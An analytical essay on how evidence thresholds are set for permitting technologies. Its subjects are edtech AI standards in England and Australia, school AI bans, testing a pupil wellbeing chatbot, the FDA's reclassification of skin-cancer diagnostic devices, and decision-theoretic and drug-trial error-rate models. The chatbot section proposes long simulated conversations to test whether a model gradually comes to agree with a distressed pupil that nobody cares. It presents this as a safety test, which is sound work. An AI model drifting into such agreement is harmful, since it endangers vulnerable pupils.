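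Several of the new requirements are specific. According to Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026), tools should not describe themselves in ways that imply they have agency, and they should limit how long a pupil can use them. They should detect signs of distress and direct pupils to human help. Developers should involve experts in child mental health in the design. Tools should not express unjustified confidence, use peer pressure to keep pupils engaged, or steer them towards paid options through biased wording or layout.

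The new criteria in the ST4S module made some products assessable for the first time, while the criteria added in England raised the standard for products that schools were already using. An unchanged tutoring chatbot that met every expectation in 2025 could therefore fall short in 2026.

The two schemes also disagree about how chatbots should handle distress. England expects a chatbot to notice when a pupil is upset and alert the school's safeguarding lead. ST4S will not assess services that monitor pupils' mental attributes or analyse their emotions. On a plain reading, a supplier could meet an English expectation by adding a feature that makes its product ineligible in Australia. Both positions have some merit. Pupils will tell a chatbot about self-harm whether or not its designers planned for it, and a product that ignores them is dangerous. But software that checks every message for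 signs of unhappiness is a surveillance system.

England's standards have so far allowed suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. Teachmate (2026), which makes an AI platform for teachers, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. The company concludes that the expectations on filtering do not apply to it because only teachers use the product, which may well be correct. It also reports that its chief executive and chief technology officer worked with the department to develop and refine the standards. Companies that build the products know which requirements are workable, but it is uncomfortable for one of them to help write the standards, decide which ones apply to it and then declare that it meets them.

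In November 2026 ministers announced plans for the Department for Education to run its own certification scheme for education technology products, and they may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies volunteer (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs and schools' record-keeping systems (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026).

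### Bans that school systems lifted or brought back

School authorities can also lift a ban on a use without writing a test. In January 2023 New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks because of concerns about learning, safety and accuracy. The schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block in May, arguing that the initial fear had overlooked the technology's potential and that students would need to understand it. His reasons support having the tool in schools, but don't show that anyone had resolved the original concerns.

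The city has since partly reversed course. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that in September 2026 it announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that students use themselves in elementary and middle schools. Parents had campaigned for the moratorium, including Kelly Clancy, who became alarmed when her son, then in fourth grade, told her that AI reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. Los Angeles soon announced restrictions for students of all ages. Because the moratorium has an end date, somebody will have to reconsider the question, but officials will know little more by then unless they use the year to collect evidence.

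Most Australian states blocked ChatGPT in public schools in early 2023, but South Australia did not. Its education department tested EdChat, a chatbot with added safeguards that it had developed with Microsoft, in eight secondary schools before offering it more widely. In a trial like this, the department can record how many pupils log in, what they ask and how often the filters are triggered, which helps it judge whether the safeguards work. But it can't tell whether pupils learned more, or relied on the chatbot instead of thinking, unless it also follows similar pupils who don't have it. The Australian Government monitors the progress of school pilots through a national taskforce, which could make such comparisons easier if the states measured the same things.

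South Korea tightened its rules on AI textbooks after a national rollout. The books entered classrooms in March 2025 with the legal status of official textbooks. In August, the National Assembly reduced them to supplementary material after complaints about errors, extra work for teachers and weak evidence that the books helped. Schools could still use them, but without the state's endorsement. A framework with only "permitted" and "prohibited" categories would not have this option.

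In the United States, some of the pressure now comes through contracts. The American Federation of Teachers, a large union, wrote a ten-principle standard that school districts can attach to their agreements with AI companies. It rules out training AI models on student data and prohibits "companion-style" chatbots that foster emotional attachment. If a company breaks the terms, the district can end the contract and seek damages. Microsoft and Anthropic have adopted the standard, and Microsoft told Keierleber that about two dozen districts were interested. Clancy called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because, in her view, it does not address AI's effects on students' wellbeing and learning.

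Other critics think the backlash has gone too far. Casap argues in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* that blanket bans could deprive children of early help with reading. New Mexico, under a court order since 2018 to improve results for its most underserved students, turned in 2025 to an AI literacy screener made by Amira Learning. A ban on all student-facing AI would presumably remove it along with the chatbots that worry parents. How much the children would lose depends on how much the screener improves reading, which a state can measure by comparing schools that use it with schools that don't.

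### A pupil wellbeing chatbot

Suppose a company wants ST4S to assess a chatbot for pupils aged 12 to 16. A pupil types that she can't sleep before exams or that her friends have stopped talking to her. The chatbot responds with questions and simple coping techniques, and alerts a member of staff if she seems to be in danger.

Removing the exclusion for health and wellbeing would not be enough to make this product assessable. Because the chatbot checks for distress, it probably also falls under the entries on student monitoring and on predicting emotions. Pupils will tell it sensitive things about themselves, so the entry on personal information applies too. A module would have to justify an exception to each of these for a narrowly defined product, perhaps one that offers general support and refers pupils to people but doesn't diagnose or treat.

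The assessors would first need to know how well the chatbot recognises a pupil in danger. Psychologists and teachers could label a large set of realistic conversations, working separately so that their disagreements show. The set should contain plenty of unclear cases, such as a pupil who writes "everyone would be better off" and then changes the subject, since almost any system will react to an explicit mention of suicide. The assessors should also break down the results by age, language and disability, because an autistic pupil or one still learning English may express distress differently.

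Even a fairly accurate detector would create work and make mistakes. Imagine that 1,000 pupils use the chatbot in a term and 20 of them write something that staff ought to see. If the detector catches 90% of those pupils and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it finds 18 and misses two. It also flags 49 pupils who are not in danger, so only about 27% of its alerts are right. The company could make the detector stricter, so that it catches 75% and wrongly flags 1%. Staff would then get about 25 alerts, of which 15 would be right, but the detector would miss five pupils instead of two. ST4S cannot determine by testing which of these is better, because the answer depends partly on how many alerts a school counsellor can follow up properly, and on how much harm a mistaken alert does to a pupil who thought she was speaking in confidence.

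The chatbot's own replies need a different kind of test. Jailbreak tests usually involve someone who is trying to make the model misbehave. A distressed pupil may cause it to misbehave without meaning to, for example by returning every night for three weeks until it gradually starts to agree that nobody cares about her. Testers would have to simulate such long exchanges and check whether the chatbot keeps directing her to people who can help. They could use the English requirements here too, to check for replies that imply the chatbot has feelings or that discourage the pupil from logging off.

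The tests also need to cover how the school responds to the chatbot's alerts. If the chatbot sends an alert at eleven on a Saturday night, somebody has to receive it, or the pupil has to get a reply that doesn't depend on the school being open. The assessors could send trial alerts in a few schools and time the response. A school with no trained person to answer alerts could reasonably be refused the product, even if the software had passed every other test.

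To protect privacy, ST4S calls for identifying details to be removed before information reaches the model, but staff can't help a pupil they can't identify. The company could replace the pupil's name with a code that only the school can match to a person. That wouldn't remove details she types herself, such as her brother's name or her street. Testers could plant such details in sample conversations and count how many reach the model. They should also ask pupils who have tried the chatbot who they think can read their messages. If many say "nobody", the warning on the first screen has failed.

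Dependence takes longer to detect, because a chatbot might calm pupils on the day and still leave them less likely to talk to a friend or a counsellor by the end of the year. ST4S would need a trial that lasts at least a few terms and compares schools that have the chatbot with similar schools that don't. Researchers should decide beforehand what would count as a bad result, and they should not treat heavy use as a sign of success. The trial would expose children to a product that no one has yet shown to be safe, so it would need consent from parents and pupils, close supervision and a rule for stopping early.

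Approving this product for two years would also be too lax. The company could keep a set of test conversations out of development and rerun them whenever it or its supplier changes the model. If the chatbot began to miss pupils it had previously flagged, the school would need to know within days.

ST4S may have to bring in clinical expertise to write such a module, because most of the difficult judgements are clinical and its working group consists of security and privacy professionals and representatives of the school sectors. Some parents would object even to a chatbot that passed, because they don't want their child to tell a company's software that they are unhappy before telling a person. ST4S could answer part of that objection by making the chatbot optional. But the working group would also have to consider that pupils who can't use an assessed chatbot may confide in a general one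 on their phones, which doesn't alert anyone at school.

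## The evidence for relaxing controls on skin-cancer software

On 25 March 2026 the FDA moved software that helps doctors assess suspicious moles from class III to class II. A company with a new product of this kind can now seek 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. The FDA had proposed the change in June 2022 and put it to a panel of outside experts a month later. Most of the experts doubted that the agency knew enough to write adequate tests.

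The Federal Register order *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* reclassified two approved products, MelaFind and Nevisense. MelaFind is a hand-held imager that photographs a mole in ten bands of light, from blue to near infrared. Its software measures how disorganised the mole's structure is and returns a positive or negative result. Nevisense passes a weak electrical current through the skin and gives a score from 0 to 10, with 3.5 or more counting as positive. Dermatologists use such devices when they are unsure whether to take a biopsy, and they make the final decision.

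### What the FDA had to decide

The legal question was whether the FDA had enough information to write special controls that give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In its briefing for the panel, the FDA (2022) explained that a device is reasonably safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks and it poses no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. It is reasonably effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

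The FDA therefore had to show only that it knew what to require of future skin-lesion devices, not that every one of them would work. That is easier, but it still requires some knowledge of how the devices perform in clinics, because a test is only useful if passing it predicts better care.

The evidence for a reclassification generally has to be public. A company's approval file is not fully public, but the FDA may use its safety and effectiveness data six years after approving the product. The FDA approved MelaFind on 1 November 2011, so it could use that file from late 2017. It approved Nevisense in June 2017, too recently to use the file in its 2022 proposal, so it relied on a published trial instead. By March 2026 it could use the Nevisense file too, but MelaFind's was still the only approval file it listed as evidence. The other evidence was published studies and the agency's databases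 of adverse events and recalls.

### The trials of MelaFind and Nevisense

MelaFind's main trial ran at seven US sites in 2007 and 2008. Dermatologists selected moles for biopsy and recorded their opinion of each without seeing the device's result. Pathologists then examined the tissue. According to the FDA's approval summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *MELAFIND*, 175 of the 1,632 eligible and readable lesions were melanomas or other high-grade lesions.

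MelaFind flagged 172 of those 175, a sensitivity of 98.3%, and the dermatologists flagged 173. The device correctly cleared 157 of the 1,457 harmless lesions, a specificity of 10.8%, and gave a positive result for the other 89%. The dermatologists cleared 82, or 5.6%. MelaFind therefore cleared 75 more harmless lesions than the dermatologists did and missed one more dangerous one.

The trial only just met its target for sensitivity. The device caught 112 of 114 melanomas, excluding cases that dermatologists had already identified as definite melanoma. The company had to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was at least 95%. The lower bound was 95.1%, and one more miss would have put it below the target. The FDA also calculated a stricter, two-sided interval, with a lower bound of 94.1%.

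These figures leave out lesions that MelaFind couldn't read, for reasons such as hair, bubbles or failed images. They included about 15% of the melanomas and high-grade lesions. Counting these as misses would lower sensitivity from 98% to about 84%. That is a harsh way to count, because under the instructions, doctors should consider a biopsy when the device gives no reading. But the 2026 controls don't specify how to count unreadable lesions, and the choice could greatly affect whether a new device passes.

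The trial also included almost no patients with dark skin. The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which is deeply pigmented. Only nine of the 1,831 enrolled lesions were on type V or VI skin, and none of those nine was among the 175 dangerous lesions. The trial therefore provides no estimate of how often MelaFind misses melanoma in these patients.

Nevisense had a larger trial and better specificity. Malvehy and colleagues tested it on 1,943 lesions, including 265 melanomas, and published the results in 2014. The FDA reports a sensitivity of 96.6%, or about nine missed melanomas, and a specificity of 34.4%. Three patients had side effects definitely caused by the device, none serious.

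It is harder to say how much either device adds to a dermatologist's judgement. In MelaFind's main trial, the dermatologists' sensitivity of 98.9% left almost no room for improvement. But that number is inflated, because a melanoma that no dermatologist suspected would never have entered the study. In a separate online study, 110 dermatologists looked at photographs and case histories from the same trial and chose to biopsy only 72% of the melanomas. MelaFind's sensitivity on the same lesions was 97%. The online study probably understates dermatologists' sensitivity, since examining a patient gives them more information than a photograph does.

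The panel that reviewed MelaFind in 2010 voted 10 to 6 that the device was safe, 8 to 6 that it was effective, and 8 to 7, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks.

### What the FDA learned after approval

When the FDA approved MelaFind, it required the company to study the device in ordinary practice. According to MedPath's *Post-Approval Study of MelaFind*, the target was for dermatologists' sensitivity with the device to exceed 110% of their sensitivity without it. A doctor who catches 80 of 100 melanomas unaided would have to catch more than 88 with the device.

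The study fell well short. Henry Lee, an FDA medical officer, presented its results at the 2022 meeting, transcribed in FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel* (2022). Dermatologists changed their decision from no biopsy to biopsy for 31% of the lesions that MelaFind flagged. Of these additional biopsies, 7% found a melanoma or high-grade lesion, which means about 13 unnecessary biopsies for each dangerous lesion found. Overall, the doctors' sensitivity rose by about 2%.

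Many patients would accept 13 small biopsies to catch one early melanoma, so this result doesn't show that the device was useless. But it falls well short of what the photograph study suggested, and the post-approval study ended early. The registry entry, *Post-Approval Study of MelaFind*, lists 487 participants and explains that "FDA withdrew requirement to complete study" in 2016.

In its place the FDA accepted another study based on stored cases. The company had modified MelaFind to show a numerical score alongside its positive or negative result, and it tested the new version with 160 dermatologists at a conference in October 2015. With the device, their average sensitivity rose from 76% to 92% and their specificity from 52% to 79%, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Approves PMA Supplement for MelaFind from STRATA Sciences* (2016). The FDA had a reasonable argument for stopping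 the original study, because the company had replaced the version being tested. But the agency gave up its main source of real-world evidence on MelaFind, and six years later its panel asked for that kind of evidence.

The published studies that Lee summarised had mixed results. Hauschild and colleagues randomly assigned 211 German dermatologists to assess 130 lesions online with or without MelaFind's results. Sensitivity was 78% with the device and 69.5% without it, but specificity was 45.8% with it and 55.9% without it. If 100 of every 1,000 suspicious moles were melanomas, close to the proportion of dangerous lesions in MelaFind's main trial, those differences would mean eight or nine more melanomas found and about 90 more unnecessary biopsies. A review of seven studies by Winkelmann and colleagues found improvements in both sensitivity and specificity.

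The FDA found only one recall and one adverse-event report in the databases. The recall covered about 65 MelaFind units, because the company had changed the user interface without permission. The adverse-event report had been filed under the wrong type of device. FDA staff took the low numbers as support for reclassification, though Lee acknowledged that such databases are incomplete. They are particularly weak evidence here because, if a device wrongly clears a melanoma, the patient may not get a diagnosis until a year later, from another doctor who never learns that the device was involved. Few people were using MelaFind, and by 2022 it was no longer on the market.

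### The July 2022 panel

The panel met on 28 and 29 July 2022 and took no formal vote. Murad Alam, a dermatologist at Northwestern University, asked why the FDA was in a hurry when it had approved only two devices. He compared the proposed controls to a "Rube Goldberg-like contraption", an absurdly complicated machine, built before anyone knew what could go wrong. Maral Skelsey, a dermatologist in Maryland, had used MelaFind extensively but stopped because of its false positives. She doubted that warnings on a label would prevent misuse of such devices.

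Veronica Rotemberg, of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, questioned the FDA's reliance on reader studies, in which doctors judge stored images. Radiologists see much the same thing in these studies as they do at work, but dermatologists normally examine patients, and Rotemberg said they perform significantly worse in reader studies than in real life. If so, a reader study overstates how much a device helps dermatologists, because the unaided doctors used as the baseline perform worse than they would in practice.

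Simon Grant, the chief executive of Nevisense's manufacturer, SciBase, also opposed the change. He emphasised the risks of these devices and argued for keeping them in class III. He had a commercial reason to object, because SciBase already had a class III approval and the change would give its future competitors an easier route. The National Center for Health Research (2022), which had no such product to protect, also objected. It warned that nothing guaranteed devices cleared through 510(k) would be as accurate as the existing ones.

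The FDA's two accounts of the meeting differ slightly. *24 Hour Summary General and Plastic Surgery Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022) reports that some members thought there was enough information to write special controls and others disagreed. In the 2026 order, the FDA acknowledges that most members disagreed. The later account is more believable because it is less convenient for the agency.

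The table sets the main objections beside the FDA's replies in the order, with a judgement on each.

| Objection | The FDA's reply | Did it meet the objection? |
|---|---|---|
| There is too little evidence from real-world use | The existing evidence is enough, and the law doesn't require real-world data first. Companies must collect data after sale unless the FDA waives this | Partly |
| Missed cancers can be very harmful | Devices must detect at least 90% of the lesions most likely to spread, or the company must justify a lower figure | Mostly |
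| Devices may work less well for some groups | Tests must cover different ages, body sites and skin types, and labels must disclose gaps | Partly, because no group has a minimum result |
| Algorithms may drift over time | Both existing devices have fixed algorithms. Significant updates need a new clearance or a plan that the FDA has cleared in advance | Yes, for changes to the software |
| Users may lack training | Labels must describe the training needed, and companies must test whether users can operate the device safely | Partly |
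| False results cause distress | This is part of the risk of false results, which the other controls address | Barely, because companies don't have to measure it |
| Two devices are too few to generalise from | The law lets the FDA write controls on the basis of a single device | Legally, but not scientifically |

The FDA's answer on real-world evidence is its weakest. The agency suggests that some of the panel's concerns were really about algorithms that keep learning during use, which neither device has. That may be true of some members, but Skelsey's complaint was about a fixed algorithm that flagged too many harmless moles in her own clinic. The FDA is right that the law doesn't require real-world data before it can write special controls, but that doesn't settle the panel's question of whether it could write good ones without such data.

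The reply about the number of devices has a similar problem. The De Novo route requires only one product, so two are legally enough. But MelaFind uses light and the other device uses electricity, so we can infer little from the MelaFind evidence about how an electrical device performs. The FDA's better argument is that each new device will still need its own clinical tests, designed for its technology.

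### The final special controls

The panel changed the outcome. The table compares the main final requirements with those the FDA proposed in *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2022).

| Final requirement | In the 2022 proposal? | Escape clause or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with the device must be more accurate than doctors without it | Yes, in similar words | Some of the data may come from after the device goes on sale |
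| At least 90% sensitivity for lesions with high metastatic potential, meaning those likely to spread | Added after the panel | The company may justify a lower figure on clinical grounds |
| A clinical justification for the device's specificity | Added after the panel | No minimum |
| Testing across age, body site and skin type, with subgroup analysis | Added after the panel | No minimum number of patients or level of accuracy per group |
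| Surveillance after sale | Added after the panel | The FDA can waive it if the earlier data are good enough |
| Consistent results across operators and difficult conditions | Added after the panel | None |
| A label describing the patients whose data helped to develop the algorithm | Added after the panel | None |
| Prescription use by physicians trained in skin cancer | Yes, but the proposed label specified dermatologists | Relies on doctors following the label |

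The comparison between aided and unaided doctors is the most important of these, because it measures what patients would gain. A device can be accurate by itself and still make no difference if doctors ignore it, or do harm if they trust it too much. But the FDA doesn't specify a measure of accuracy, and it doesn't rule out reader studies. It does require the tests to reflect "anticipated conditions of use", which gives reviewers grounds to reject a study that consists only of photographs, though it's unclear whether they will.

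Surveillance after sale is the FDA's main concession to the panel. The agency expects the company to submit a study plan within 30 days of clearance and generally to have it approved within 90. The company should enrol half the patients within two years and all of them within three. On this schedule, the complete results will arrive more than three years after doctors start using the device. The FDA describes these dates as general expectations, so they are not fixed legal deadlines.

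The delay matters most for patients with dark skin. Melanoma is rare among them, and a trial of normal size may include only a few cases or, like MelaFind's, none. The FDA intends surveillance to help fill this gap. If it waives surveillance, the label must still disclose that nobody has validated the device for these patients, but doctors can't tell from that warning how likely the device is to be wrong.

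The final order is broader than the proposal in one respect. Both approved devices are for lesions that might be melanoma, and MelaFind is not designed to detect other skin cancers. Renata Block, a physician assistant on the panel, worried that reclassification would loosen the rules for devices that look for those other cancers. An FDA official replied that the discussion concerned only melanoma. But the final device type covers "lesions suspicious for skin cancer", so Block's concern was better founded than the official's answer implied. A company with a detector for basal cell carcinoma, a common cancer that rarely spreads, would still have to show that its product is equivalent to an existing one.

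The order does not cover general screening or phone apps that let people check their own moles. Several commenters wanted non-specialists to be allowed to use the reclassified devices, but the FDA refused because the devices' performance depends on a trained person choosing which moles to examine. The FDA has put a separate type of device, for physicians in general, into class II through De Novo.

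### What 90% sensitivity allows

A device with 90% sensitivity misses 10 of every 100 lesions of the kind most likely to spread. At the rates measured in their trials, MelaFind would miss about two of every 100 dangerous lesions and Nevisense three or four of every 100 melanomas. A successor could miss several times as many as either and still meet the 90% minimum. But 90% may not be enough in practice, because the successor would also have to pass the equivalence review, in which the FDA asks whether a device with different technology is as safe and effective as the older one. The doctor may also catch a lesion that the device misses.

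A program can have high sensitivity without being able to recognize skin cancer. If it flagged nine moles in ten at random, it would have 90% sensitivity and 10% specificity. One commenter therefore suggested requiring sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100%, the total that random guessing produces. MelaFind's add up to about 109% and Nevisense's to 131%. The FDA did not adopt this rule, but a random program should fail the requirement that the device make doctors more accurate.

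The size of the test also matters. If a device detects nine of ten dangerous lesions, its observed sensitivity is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is about 61%, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be far below the minimum. If it detects 90 of 100, the lower bound is about 84%.

To show with 95% confidence that true sensitivity is at least 90%, a company would need to test its device on at least 29 dangerous lesions without missing any. If the true sensitivity were exactly 90%, the chance of detecting all 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. With 28 lesions the chance is 5.2%, just above the 5% limit. If the device misses one lesion, the company needs 46 lesions in total.

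The order sets no such bound, although a commenter had recommended requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90%. The FDA's final wording requires testing to "demonstrate at least 90% sensitivity", but doesn't specify whether the observed result or the lower bound has to reach 90%. Reviewers can still require the lower bound to reach it, and labels must report confidence intervals, so a careful dermatologist could see that a result came from a small sample. With a published bound, every company would have known in advance how many cancers its trial needed to include.

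### The earlier case of mammography software

At the 2022 meeting, FDA staff argued that skin devices should get the same treatment as similar radiology software, which was already in class II. In January 2020 the FDA had reclassified medical image analyzers, which mark suspicious areas on mammograms, breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays and dental X-rays. Companies had to show that the software improved readers' performance, and could use reader studies to do so. The FDA set no minimum sensitivity and did not make surveillance after sale a special control.

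By then researchers had studied the mammography software, known as computer-aided detection, in hundreds of thousands of women, with discouraging results. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) compared US clinics before and after they adopted the software. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity increased from 80.4% to 84%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

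*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) found no benefit either. It covered about 324,000 women screened by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Radiologists who worked both ways had significantly lower sensitivity when they used the software. These studies were observational, so differences between patients or clinics may explain some of the results, but such differences are unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

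The FDA could still reclassify the software because the legal question was whether the agency could write adequate controls, not whether existing products helped patients. But the mammography studies are also evidence about the controls. Software that had looked useful in tests on stored images did little for patients once radiologists used it every day. Rotemberg had described radiology as the field where reader studies are most realistic, and even there they predicted clinical results poorly, so the panel's request for real-world evidence on skin devices seems reasonable.

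Newer mammography software has done much better. In a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, Hernström and colleagues (2025) found that screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers than standard screening, with no significant increase in false positives. It also required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Keeping all such software in class III because older products had disappointed could have delayed products that work.

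The Swedish researchers learned this from a large trial in a working screening programme. The FDA's 2020 controls did not require such a trial. The skin-cancer controls are stricter, since the FDA can require companies to study their devices in ordinary practice. But the FDA had the same power over MelaFind, and it let the company stop after a conference study.

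## How much evidence should be enough

No trial can prove that a use is safe, so whoever decides has to accept some doubt. The FDA accepted some when it set a minimum of 90% sensitivity for skin-lesion software. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing how much doubt to accept. The rule may be useful in practice mainly because using it requires people to say how bad they think a mistake would be.

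### Weighing benefits against losses

Let p be the probability that a use is unsafe, B the benefit of permitting it if it is safe, and L the loss from permitting it if it is unsafe. B and L are both measured relative to prohibiting the use. Permitting it has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive when p is below B/(B + L).

If the loss would be nine times the benefit, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The framework's owner should permit the use if p is 8% and exclude it if p is 12%.

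A control can change whether a use should be permitted even if the estimate of p stays the same. Suppose a school assigns trained staff to handle a wellbeing chatbot's alerts, and this reduces the loss from nine times the benefit to four times. The threshold doubles from 10% to 20%. If the arrangement also makes the chatbot a fifth less useful, the threshold is 0.8/(0.8 + 4), or about 17%, which is still well above the original 10%.

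Doctors have a version of this rule for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who advised treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a doctor may treat malaria even when it is fairly unlikely, because it can kill quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

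Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients give harms more weight than benefits. Similarly, if parents consider a false alert about their child from a school's AI twice as bad as the school does, L doubles and the 10% threshold falls to about 5%.

The rule can also be used to infer from a decision how an assessor weighs loss against benefit. An assessor who refuses a use with a 2% chance of being unsafe is implicitly treating the loss as at least 49 times the benefit. That ratio may be reasonable for a product that could miss a suicidal pupil, but it would be odd for a lesson-planning tool.

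### When waiting is worth its cost

The simple rule covers only the choice between permitting a use now and excluding it for good, but the owner could often run a pilot first. Suppose a safe use would provide 10 units of benefit over ten years, and an unsafe one would cause an irreversible loss of 90 units. A one-year pilot would delay the benefit and so lose one unit of it, but would show for certain whether the use is safe. Suppose also that the pilot is too small to do much harm itself.

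| Chance that the use is unsafe | Value of permitting now | Value of running the pilot first | Value of excluding for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.0 | 8.9 | 0 |
| 8% | 2.0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| 20% | −10.0 | 7.2 | 0 |

At a risk of 8%, the simple rule would permit the use, but running the pilot first is worth four times as much as permitting it without one. At 20%, the rule would exclude the use, although it is probably safe and a pilot could establish that. Skipping the pilot makes sense only if the risk is below about 1.1%.

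Real pilots sometimes give wrong results. Even if this one missed a quarter of unsafe uses and rejected a tenth of safe ones, it would be worth 5.7 units at a risk of 8%, compared with 2 units for immediate permission.

Economists call the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value", a concept the OECD credits to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Much of this value disappears if the owner can undo the decision. Suppose ordinary use would reveal the fault within a year, and the owner could then withdraw permission after losing only 9 units. At a risk of 8%, permitting now would be worth 8.5 units, slightly more than the pilot. Delay is therefore worth more for a tool that could leak a pupil's confidences, which a school can't take back, than for a lesson planner, which it can stop using if it turns out to be bad.

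The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar argument against slowing AI down. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his study, some effects, such as whether AI replaces workers, are hard to assess without real deployment. Regulators then learn little from delay, although Gans accepts that the argument weakens if they can't reverse the rollout. Gans (2024) also warns that the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. He cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

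A gradual rollout combines some of the advantages of both approaches. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator that learns from both the passage of time and wider use. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company may scale up in each period and adjust the cap as evidence arrives. An education department might allow a chatbot in eight schools, then in eighty if the results are good.

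In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the cap has the best worst-case guarantee even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm. The company is more eager than society to expand, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, it probably has a reason that society would share. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. These results assume that the regulator can observe the scale of use and enforce limits on it, which is easier with school contracts than with an app that pupils download themselves.

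### Repeated applications

An evidence threshold offers little protection if applicants can keep reapplying until they pass by chance. Suppose each review wrongly passes an unsafe use 5% of the time. If an applicant submits the same use, unchanged, to ten independent reviews, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Reviews are independent only if their errors come from something that varies each time, such as which patients enrol in a trial. If the error comes from a permanent gap in the test, an unchanged product will get the same result every time, so ten attempts are no more dangerous than one. But repeated attempts can also be more dangerous than independent ones. A company that learns which test conversations its chatbot failed can correct only those replies, which raises its chance of passing without making the chatbot safer for pupils.

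One remedy is to require new evidence with each application, as the FDA does before it changes the class of an established device type. This stops a company from resubmitting the same file, but the company could still run small trials until one turns out well.

The owner can deal with lucky trials by analysing all the attempts together. Suppose a safe use passes 90% of the time, an unsafe one passes 5% of the time, and the two are initially equally likely. If a use passes on its first attempt, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 5%. If it fails once and then passes, the probability is about 35%. With a threshold of 10%, the owner should permit the use in the first case but not in the second. The earlier failure matters less if the company can show that it has fixed the fault. This method requires companies to disclose their failed trials.

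Another option is to make each retry harder. The owner could accept a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe use on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and halve it again for each later attempt. The total chance can never exceed 5%, even if the attempts are not independent. For a skin-cancer device, a company that wanted to show at least 90% sensitivity would have to detect 36 dangerous lesions without a miss on its first attempt, 42 on its second and 49 on its third. The drawback is that a safe product that fails once through bad luck faces a longer and more expensive trial.

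### Error rates for drugs

Drug trials conventionally allow an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whether the disease is mild or fatal. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calculates which error rate would do patients the least harm overall.

Montazerhodjat and Lo's model counts the harm from two kinds of mistake. If the FDA approves an ineffective drug, patients suffer its side effects, which the model sets at 0.07 per patient for every drug. If the FDA rejects an effective drug, patients are left with the disease, whose severity Montazerhodjat and Lo estimate from US data on deaths and disability. On a scale where 1 is the worst, pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The model also counts harm during the trial, when some participants take a useless drug or everyone else waits for a good one. It assumes an even chance that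 a drug works, and Montazerhodjat and Lo use it to find the trial size and pass mark that minimise the expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
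| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the final version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the optimal error rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the standard 2.5% is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lenient for milder ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backward from a trial with a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of passing an effective drug. They found that this design would be best for a disease with a severity of only 0.02 and about 17,500 patients.

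The error rates in the table give the chance that an ineffective drug passes, whereas p would be the chance that a particular drug is ineffective, given its results. But the same threshold rule applies in the model. For pancreatic cancer, B/(B + L) is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or about 91%, so under the model, a drug with borderline results would pass even if it was about 90% likely not to work.

That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If Montazerhodjat and Lo assume a 60% chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works instead of 50%, the best error rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. An average figure for side effects may be much too low for a toxic cancer drug, and a useless drug may also cost patients money or keep them from trying a better one. Companies might also submit more weak drugs if they knew that over a quarter of ineffective ones would pass.

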